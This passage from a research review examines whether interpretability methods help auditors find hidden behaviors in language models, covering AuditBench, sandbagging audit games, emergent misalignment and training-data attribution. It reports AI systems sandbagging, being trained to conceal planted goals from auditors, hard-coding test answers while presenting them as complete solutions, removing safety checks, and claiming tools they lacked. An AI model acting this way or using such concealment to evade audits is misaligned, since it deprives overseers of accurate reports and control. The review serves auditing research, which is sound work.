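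When the user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary cooking subjects, such as herbs, promoted the word more strongly. The researchers had directly trained the model to recommend chocolate, and it seems to have learned this as a habit as well as through its general objective. Even so, pushing the bias features in the negative direction changed the answer to "vegetables".

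Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the objective, the list of biases and the replies they would trace. They learned how the model produced the behavior. The bias features were active in every dialog, and one bias had a largely separate pathway. Like the rhyming result, these are discoveries about mechanisms behind known behavior. They do not show that the team would have found the objective if it had started with only the decomposition.

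A blinded team might have noticed a feature that was active in 100 dialogs and almost no other text. But many features probably respond to the dialog format, so the team would still have had to pick this one out and understand its label. Some of the other bias features would have been harder to recognize, because the texts that activated them most strongly were harder to interpret.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

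An auditing game with human players is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterward. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent that starts each audit with no knowledge of previous ones. The benchmark's 56 models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviors, two ways of planting a behavior, and two ways of training a model not to disclose it.

The behaviors range from obvious to rare. One model flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third treats users normally unless they are Anthropic researchers, to whom it gives only positive feedback. All the main models were built from Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

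Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior by training a model on either conversations or documents. The conversations included 3,000 that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the documents were 40,000 synthetic reports of tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. In the milder method, a model learned to imitate replies from which another model had removed any confession. The stronger method also penalized the replies that contained confessions. In a March 2026 summary, they report that before this training, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

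Each audit followed the same steps:

1. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool.
2. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens.
3. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior.
4. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. One correct guess counted as a success.

The researchers tested 13 configurations, consisting of chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model, which makes 896 audits per configuration. The table shows the overall success rates that they report for some of them:

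| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with honesty steering, which pushes activations toward honest replies | 22.3% |
| Chat with transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat with scaffolded prefilling, which supplies the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Chat with scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
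| Chat with scaffolded text completion, which has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

"Scaffolded" means that an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, so the agent doesn't have to invent them. Without scaffolding, the same three sampling techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, slightly worse than chat alone.

The white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words) and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations). Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops and uses such tools, so they had no obvious reason to underrate them.

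### Why the training method matters

The black-box tools led mostly because they did well on models that had learned their behavior from documents. On these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder anti-confession training and 82.6% after the stronger. A model recently trained on thousands of documents about itself may produce something similar when it continues raw text, which would help explain these rates. A model with an ordinary hidden objective would not necessarily have trained on such documents, so there might be none to recover.

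On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger anti-confession training. On that hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better. The average success rate across configurations was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. The best overall result is therefore weak evidence for what an auditor should use on models like those in the hardest group.

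The white-box tools' results also depended on the models' training. After the milder anti-confession training, the five tools averaged 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, the tools averaged 34.4% and chat alone 33.5%. After the stronger training, the tools averaged about 3.5 points below chat alone on both kinds of model.

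### One behavior that an SAE helped to find

SAEs helped most with a model that expressed skepticism about regulating AI when it discussed particular laws. The model had learned this behavior from documents and received the milder anti-confession training. The agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE.

The SAE tool recorded the model's features on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active at each token. Another language model then discarded features that concerned only low-level properties like syntax, and positions where the active features had no common theme. The remaining list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found that the model was skeptical of regulating AI but not of regulating other industries.

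The agent had not named the subject in advance, so here decomposition suggested an unanticipated behavior in a blinded test. However, the agent did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. Activation oracles also read the model's activations, so this case is better evidence for looking inside the model than for SAEs in particular.

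The researchers also chose this case from a large set of results, and they had used the same model while developing their tools. They had chosen settings, such as the threshold for a common theme, by testing the tools on 12 of the 56 models. Those 12 covered six behaviors, including skepticism about AI regulation.

None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, possibly because its behavior depended on an input that the generic prompts did not include. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another. The model often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the input it needed. When a behavior appears only on inputs an auditor has not tried, a tool that generates likely inputs can be more useful than one that examines activations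 on inputs the auditor already has.

### The gap between evidence and a correct guess

A tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the investigator agent succeed, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they had also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained strong evidence for the true behavior. This is easier than the agent's task, since the judge is given the true behavior and only has to recognize evidence for it.

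When one of the models faced an impossible programming problem, it wrote code that returned the expected answers to the specific tests and presented this as a complete solution. The SAE output included a closely related feature, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knew about the behavior would see the connection immediately, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem, which would have exposed the cheating.

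To find this behavior, the agent had to use the feature's subject to form a hypothesis about what the model did wrong, then design a prompt to test it. The feature helped only with the subject. Language models normally represent programming formats, and the label contained no sign that the model was cheating.

The agent also made poor use of black-box tools. Petri's summaries of one model directly described the planted behavior, which was growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. The agent never called ordinary text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, although the scaffolded version was the most successful tool.

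A tool could make the agent worse at auditing. Models under honesty steering often falsely admitted to misbehavior, which sent the agent after false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the habit of deferring to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 with chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 of 64 runs compared with 60.

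The poor result for SAEs could reflect the agent's limits as much as the tool's. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's lightweight line of models, and a stronger investigator might have made better use of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. But stronger agents may not be enough. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on behaviors that nobody had planted. They gave it an SAE and two other tools that read activations, and none of them improved its predictions.

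A feature helps an auditor only if they can pick it out of a long list, interpret it and act on it, so the gap counts as part of the result. If human auditors are better at this than the agent, AuditBench understates how much SAEs can help them, but nobody has run the same comparison with people.

### Ten guesses and no innocent models

AuditBench measures how often an agent finds a behavior known to be present. It does not penalize wrong guesses, so an agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones still succeeds. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs, the chance that at least one of four independent runs contains the right answer is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. But an auditor who combines those runs has up to 40 guesses to check, and most of them are wrong.

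Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behavior, so the agent never has to decide whether a model has one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which an automated auditor received transcripts from AuditBench models and from the original Llama 70B, which had no planted behavior. The auditor could conclude that nothing was hidden.

For the original Llama, the auditor reached that conclusion in only 8% of attempts when the prompt asked the model directly about a hidden behavior, compared with 49% and 53% for two other prompts. With the direct prompt, the auditor usually reported that the model secretly wanted to maximize user engagement, because the model made up that goal when asked. The researchers note that this goal is vague and could apply to most models, so a careful auditor might learn to disregard it. Still, the result shows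 that an auditor who expects a hidden goal can easily find one.

### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did include innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation, for example by deliberately giving poor answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic.

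A red team trained five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, performing worse than they could on at least one evaluation unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any model odd habits to make it look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which evaluations.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that it had trained to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

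The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, including the probability of each possible answer. Cedar's mistakes therefore looked genuine, and reading the transcripts did not expose it. The deception probes consistently gave Cedar high scores, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on this. The same probes responded to two harmless habits that the red team had planted to trigger them, overusing double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions.

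Training worked better. The blue team trained each model on a single correct answer to an evaluation question and checked whether its overall score jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the blue team correctly identified it as sandbagging. Oak sandbagged only on a set of computer security challenges, and the team ran out of time to set up training on those. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training also raised the score of a model that was not sandbagging by 10 points on one evaluation, so the team continued to suspect that model.

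The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers examined Cedar and Oak with existing SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B. Among the most active features were some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could suggest that a model was holding back. But the original Llama's most active feature on the evaluations was labeled as explaining why it could not fulfill an unethical request, although it had not refused anything. An auditor could have mistaken this for sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over how much SAEs would have helped.

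Unlike in AuditBench, the blue team in this game knew that it was looking for sandbagging. In Peng and colleagues' terms, the team knew the concept but was uncertain where it applied. The team still failed, which suggests that finding a behavior can be hard even when auditors know what to look for. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and five models are too few to provide reliable error rates for any method.

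### Traces left by narrow training

Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find by looking inside a model. Researchers usually plant them through narrow fine-tuning, which is additional training on a limited range of material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training changes a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

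Their method needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one. They run 10,000 ordinary texts through both, subtract the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, and average the differences at each of the first five tokens:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original))

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j in a middle layer. Suppose the layer has two neurons. On two unrelated texts, the original activations are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the fine-tuned ones are (1.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 1.9). The differences are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1), which average to (0.5, 0). The change in the second neuron depends on the text and cancels out, but the change in the first is the same for both texts and remains.

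The researchers interpret the average difference by translating it into words and by using it to steer the model. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats, and its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats.

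Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, using an agent that did not know the subject of the training. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. For most of the fine-tuned models, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
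|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method's advantage over chat is much larger than that of any white-box tool in AuditBench. It only subtracts and averages, without using an SAE or a circuit.

The researchers think that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their own training text, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

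Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the traces. When the training contained as much ordinary text as text about the planted subject, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But in one small Llama model, the mixture also weakened the planted beliefs. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

These results are a reason to discount white-box successes on planted behaviors. They may also help explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped most with models trained on documents about a single behavior, and hardly at all with models whose training was half ordinary conversation. The two groups differed in other ways too, which could account for the gap. The reward-model-bias model also learned its biases from documents on one subject, and the SAE in its original audit had trained on those documents.

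More realistic sandbagging could also be easier to detect with white-box tools. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned to underperform as a reflex, without representing themselves as sandbagging. A model that deliberately hid its abilities might represent that intention more clearly.

### The missing circuit study

A search found no blinded audit that included a task-based circuit study. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations is a circuit study, and neither team in the sandbagging game used one. The closest example is the attribution-graph study of the reward-model-bias model, but it was unblinded and relied on a decomposition. The blinded evidence therefore compares decomposition with chat, prompting and other white-box tools, but not with task-based circuit study.

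AuditBench's scoring would make such a comparison awkward, because an agent succeeds by naming the hidden behavior, while a circuit study needs a behavior to start from. Once the agent suspects that a model cheats on programming tests, it can give the model an impossible problem and read the answer, which is much easier than tracing a circuit. A circuit study could help only if it started from an ordinary behavior and led to the hidden one, as the study of indirect objects led to prompts on which the model made mistakes.

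The sandbagging game would suit a circuit study better, because the evaluations provide tasks with known answers. But the blue team did not have the password, so they could not use the most obvious pair of prompts, the same question with and without it. The difference between those prompts would isolate the components that make Cedar underperform.

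## Behaviors that nobody planted

When a behavior arises by accident, no one knows in advance what a search should find, so researchers cannot score the search the way AuditBench scores its audits. They can still ask whether testing the model's outputs or examining its internals exposed the behavior first.

### Bad advice and a change of character

In 2025, Betley and collaborators fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme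 and counterfeiting.

The outputs had therefore already exposed the behavior, and the OpenAI team used an SAE to look for the mechanism:

1. They ran 44 questions that were likely to elicit misbehavior through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million SAE features in the middle layer.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000.
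3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features while another model graded its answers for malice. They adjusted the strength for the 40 most effective features so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, then kept the best 10.
4. They read the texts on which those 10 features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was number 10 in the ranking. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks, especially prompts to play an unscrupulous character. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

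Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. In their explanation, a malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. In a test that supports this, steering the original model toward the toxic persona made it better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice.

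Steering GPT-4o toward the feature also produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. Later studies measured similar effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in ordinary models to as much as 62%, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the feature whose activity had fallen most after fine-tuning. This feature seemed to represent the model's usual character as a helpful assistant, and steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1%.

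A persona feature could still describe a model's misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. This strengthens the case that personas are a cause, but the researchers needed the idea of a persona before they could extract the directions.

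### Repeating the search without the misbehavior

The OpenAI team relied on already knowing about the misbehavior both when they chose the 44 questions and when they graded the steered answers. They acknowledge that this gave them an unfair advantage over an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong. To see how much the questions mattered, they replaced them with 100 examples from each training dataset and repeated the ranking.

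| Feature | Rank using the 44 questions | Rank using training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

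The four most important features all stayed in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor who read those 100 labels could plausibly have become suspicious of a model that was supposed to have learned only about cars. This is the study's best evidence that someone could have used an SAE to detect the problem before knowing about it, but it remains hypothetical because the people reading the list already knew which features mattered. The second ranking also covers only the first half of the search. The other half is finding out which features cause harm. The team did this by measuring a harm they could already name, and they say they don't know how well that step would work without one.

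The models were also favorable cases for detection because their fine-tuning was brief and narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that such training is easy to detect in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues expected misaligned features to be among the most prominent changes.

In some experiments, the toxic persona feature was a more sensitive monitor than the misalignment test. With 5% bad data in the training mixture, the feature was already more active, while the model still scored 0% on the test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the team had selected the feature for its connection to this kind of misbehavior, so the result is stronger evidence for using features to watch for a known problem than for using them to find an unknown one.

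The team also trained GPT-4o on solutions that cheated on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the misalignment test too, though its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The researchers suspected subtler problems and wrote further tests, which showed that the model more often claimed to have used tools it did not have, removed safety checks that blocked a goal, and invented facts about events after its training. The feature's higher activity matched a real change in behavior, but the researchers discovered that change through tests they had thought to write.

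An auditor watching only the toxic persona feature would have missed the misalignment in some versions of GPT-4o trained on human-written text. These models gave misaligned answers, many of them borderline incoherent, without much activity in that feature. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon.

OpenAI had trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request. When users asked this model for help with an ordinary problem in their lives, it sometimes recommended suicide. Nobody had known about this behavior, the most alarming surprise in the study, until it appeared in the model's answers to the 44 questions.

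### Other routes to the persona explanation

The persona idea could also have come from reading a model's written reasoning. When the OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This approach works only for models that write out their reasoning. At about the same time, Soligo and collaborators subtracted average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The resulting direction could also make a model misaligned, and removing it made misaligned models behave better. Their method required labeled examples of the misbehavior, and it did not provide a description of what the direction represents. Wang and colleagues report that the SAE gave them hypotheses to test immediately and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods, but they did not measure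 the difference.

A task-based circuit study could in principle have found the link between bad advice and malice by starting from the narrow task and examining how the fine-tuned model produces bad car advice. The toxic persona makes such advice more likely, so some of the circuit's components would probably carry the persona. But the researchers would have needed to suspect that the model's character was involved, because nothing about an attention head shows that it contributes to a persona. They would also have needed a metric that circuit discovery could use to measure the difference between good and bad advice, which is spread over a whole reply. To start from the malicious answers instead, they would have had to know about them already.

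### Describing a difference from the outputs alone

In the diffing comparison by Kempf and colleagues, the model trained on risky financial advice was also emergently misaligned. The language model described the trained model's advice as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The SAE method described it as advice presented as a "simplified or overly confident solution", which is less likely to worry an auditor. Neither description mentioned a persona.

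The Gemini comparison is more relevant because nobody had planted or documented the differences. Besides the increase in tables, the share of replies with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1% in the preview version. The language model's hypothesis about tables scored 3.0 for abstractness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.33 for the SAE method's hypothesis about pipes and hyphens. A third method, which located the tokens on which two models differed most, also found mostly low-level formatting differences.

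In the Gemma comparison, only the language model produced the hypothesis that the retrained model's responses contained more false claims. This hypothesis applied to 26.5% of the 500 test prompts and identified the right model in 72.0% of those (about 95 right and 37 wrong). OpenAI's SAE used the activations of the models being compared, an advantage neither method had here, so this result does not show how a language model would do against OpenAI's procedure.

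*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an auditor agent that automates more of this work by both proposing and checking differences between two models. A circuit study would have contributed little to the Gemini case, because researchers would first have had to suspect that the new version preferred tables, and they could have checked that by counting tables. Outsiders also cannot trace circuits in the model because Google has not released its weights.

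### Preferences hidden in human ratings

Some unwanted behavior comes from the training data. Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which people have chosen the better of two replies. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to find out what these choices reward.

For each pair of replies, they converted both texts into lists of numbers with an embedding model and subtracted one from the other. They trained a small SAE on the differences, with just 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept only descriptions that worked on new examples. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant. Some of the results were:

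| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

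LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots online. Its voters disliked refusals more than anything else the SAE measured. When the researchers read the examples, they found that voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe replies over correct refusals of toxic requests. Raters for HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, had the opposite preference. Many developers mix the two datasets, so they may be training models on contradictory preferences.

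The result for sustainability shows that taking a feature at face value can be misleading. The examples suggested that raters disliked mentions of sustainability because they had no bearing on what the users had asked. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

The researchers confirmed that the refusal feature mattered by changing the training data. A reward model trained on the original LMArena votes was right on 8.9% of safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest raised accuracy to 46.2%, without a measurable loss on other subjects.

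The SAE found the unsafe preferences without being set up to look for refusals, but earlier work had already found signs of the problem. Ivison and collaborators observed in 2024 that training on LMArena data made models less safe. Zeng and collaborators had also found unsafe votes in the data by prompting a language model and clustering its descriptions. The SAE's main contribution was to connect a known harm to particular votes that a developer could correct. However, when Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, a different prompting method, the latter missed the unsafe preferences and produced fewer statistically significant preferences. Whether a language model can replace the SAE here seems to depend on how researchers use the language model.

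The SAE also missed some of the information that predicts votes. Its features predicted them with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, while a reward model that learned directly from the replies scored 0.766. The researchers estimate that the features captured 67% of what the reward model had learned. The rest could include harmless details of wording or another preference as troubling as the one against refusals.

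This use of an SAE does not examine a chatbot, so a circuit study could not directly replace it. Researchers could train a reward model on the votes and trace how it scores refusals compared with compliant replies. But they would first have to suspect that voters punished refusals, and they could then check that in the votes without training a model.

### A failure found by clustering

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report one case in which the internal method exposed a harmful behavior first. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions, and compared the versions from just before and just after training on preference data.

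Their method represents a change in behavior and a training example in the same way. If the earlier version answers prompt p with reply r₀ and the later one answers with r₁, the change in behavior is:

v(behavior) = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

Here ā is the average activation over the tokens of a reply. For a training pair d, the corresponding vector is:

v(d) = ā(accepted reply) − ā(rejected reply)

The researchers ran all these texts through the earlier version of the model, so the vectors are comparable. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for each change in behavior and each training pair. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of length. If the change in behavior has the vector (2, 1), a training pair with the vector (4, 2) has a similarity of 1, which suggests that it encouraged the change. A pair with (−1, 2) has a similarity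 of 0, and one with (−2, −1) has a similarity of −1, meaning that it pushed the model the other way.

Xiao and Aranguri did this for a random sample of real user prompts and training pairs, then clustered the results and read the clusters. One cluster showed a new habit of bolding titles, and another showed longer replies to greetings like "Hi". A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier version of the model had refused and the later one had answered. The matching training pairs were mislabeled, with the reply that complied with a harmful request marked as accepted and the refusal marked as rejected.

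Reading this cluster led the researchers to discover that OLMo 2 refused a harmful request on its own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, the model complied 7.63% of the time, while the earlier version almost never did. Standard safety tests tend to miss this because they present the harmful request without the extra instruction.

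To test the connection with the training data, the researchers changed the data and retrained the model. They ranked all 378,341 pairs by similarity to the behavior and either removed the top pairs or switched their labels. They also tried three other rankings: a random one, one based on gradients, and one based on a language model's ratings of how toxic the replies were. The table gives the rate of harmful replies after each change.

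| Ranking | Remove 3,000 pairs | Remove 30,000 pairs | Switch 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Language model | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation similarity | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The activation method did best with large changes, while the language model did best when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Switching labels at random also reduced harmful replies, so part of the benefit of switching did not depend on finding the right pairs. But removing the pairs the activation method selected worked much better than removing random ones, which is strong evidence that those pairs helped cause the behavior.

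The objection about traces from narrow training also does not apply to this finding, because OLMo 2's developers trained it on a broad dataset that they had not designed to produce any hidden behavior. But the finding comes from one model family, and people still had to read the clusters and work out what triggered the compliance. The researchers tested the language model only on ranking the training data, after they had identified the behavior. Since a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful reply, a language model that compared replies from the two versions might also have found the problem.

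The method groups prompts and training examples by raw activations, without splitting the activations into features, so this isn't a success for SAEs either. The result supports searching a model's internals without first naming a behavior, which is a broader idea than unsupervised decomposition.

A task-based study could have compared the same harmful request with and without the formatting instruction, which is an unusually good pair of prompts, but researchers would first have needed to suspect that such an instruction could weaken a refusal. A study of refusal that used only plain harmful requests would have missed the failure, since both versions of the model refuse those. Testing the circuit on varied templates might have exposed it, but only if one of them happened to set a word limit.

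### Features in system cards

Developers also examine internal features before releasing a model and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These reports also cover many behavioral tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an alignment assessment that included stress tests in unusual and extreme scenarios. When a card mentions a feature for deception, it matters what led the investigators to examine that feature.

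The researchers could have searched the labels for "deception", but they would already have had to suspect it. They could have ranked features by how much each one changed during training, as OpenAI did, and noticed deception near the top. Or they could have started from something the model did and looked for the features that contributed to it. Only the ranking can reveal a concept without someone first naming it or noticing suspicious behavior.

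The published account of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fits the third description best. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card, explains that Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally. Gradients measure influence on a particular output, so someone has to choose the output first. The summary lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", but does not distinguish those that investigators searched for from those they found without looking for them.

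A language model trained on crime novels will probably have a feature for avoiding suspicion, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku had one for rabbits, so finding such a feature doesn't show how the model behaves. The feature becomes informative when it is active while the model is doing something that looks innocent. An investigator might then learn that an apparent mistake was deliberate. The mechanism would be unexpected, but somebody would already have chosen to examine the action.

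The same card also includes tests for behaviors that someone had to anticipate. In one, according to *Section 4b* of the summary, Anthropic checked whether its models rated a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. For Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

A circuit study of a suspicious action would again need a contrasting prompt. This prompt would be especially hard to write when the action is one step in a long task, because changing an early detail can change everything that follows. The investigators would also have to suspect the action before they began the study.

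## How much each approach covers and what it costs

Most published searches found something. An auditor also needs to know how likely a search is to miss a behavior and how much it costs to run.

### Four conditions for a discovery

To find something unanticipated by looking inside a model, an auditor needs four things to go right:

1. Someone runs an input on which the relevant computation happens.
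2. The computation appears in the units that the method uses, such as attention heads or features.
3. Someone notices it among everything else that those units reveal.
4. That person interprets it correctly.

Coverage is therefore a chain, and the chance of a discovery is a product:

P(discovery) = P(run) × P(captured | run) × P(noticed | captured) × P(understood | noticed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each chance assumes that all the earlier conditions held. The table shows an example for a behavior that nobody has thought of, and all the numbers are invented.

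| Condition | Unsupervised decomposition | Task-based circuit study |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Captured | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Noticed | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Understood | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance of discovery | 0.042 | 0.018 |

The numbers are invented, so the totals don't show which approach is better, but the example shows where an improvement would help. If the task-based researchers did everything after the first step perfectly, their chance of a discovery would still be only 0.05, because they would run the right input only 1 time in 20. If they raised their chance of running the right input to 0.5 and changed nothing else, their chance of a discovery would be 0.18. For the decomposition, a perfect set of features would raise the total from 0.042 to 0.07, while perfect noticing would raise it to 0.21.

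A task-based study uses prompts written for one behavior, so it will rarely include the input that triggers another. Researchers can run any text through a trained decomposition, without templates or counterfactuals, but it gives them far too many features to examine. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and Ameisen and colleagues report that an average of 235 are active on each token. Reading all the feature labels at one a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would take 250 years.

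Auditors who use unsupervised decomposition have to filter the features it produces, for example by ranking them by how much they changed in fine-tuning. They can then notice only the features that pass the filter. Even with a short list, an auditor can miss a relevant feature, since the AuditBench agent sometimes was shown one and did not investigate it.

An attribution graph filters features by their influence on one output. This makes noticing easier, but the second condition fails more often. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The estimate covers the last three conditions together, because it counts only prompts that somebody had already chosen to run. It also counts a prompt as a success if the researchers learned something about how the model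 produced an output, which is easier than finding a hidden objective. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Trying several prompts should help. If each prompt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, four prompts would give a 68% chance of at least one success, and eight would give 90%. But the chances are probably not independent, because if the transcoder has no feature for a concept, every graph that depends on that concept will have the same gap.

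### What escapes a decomposition

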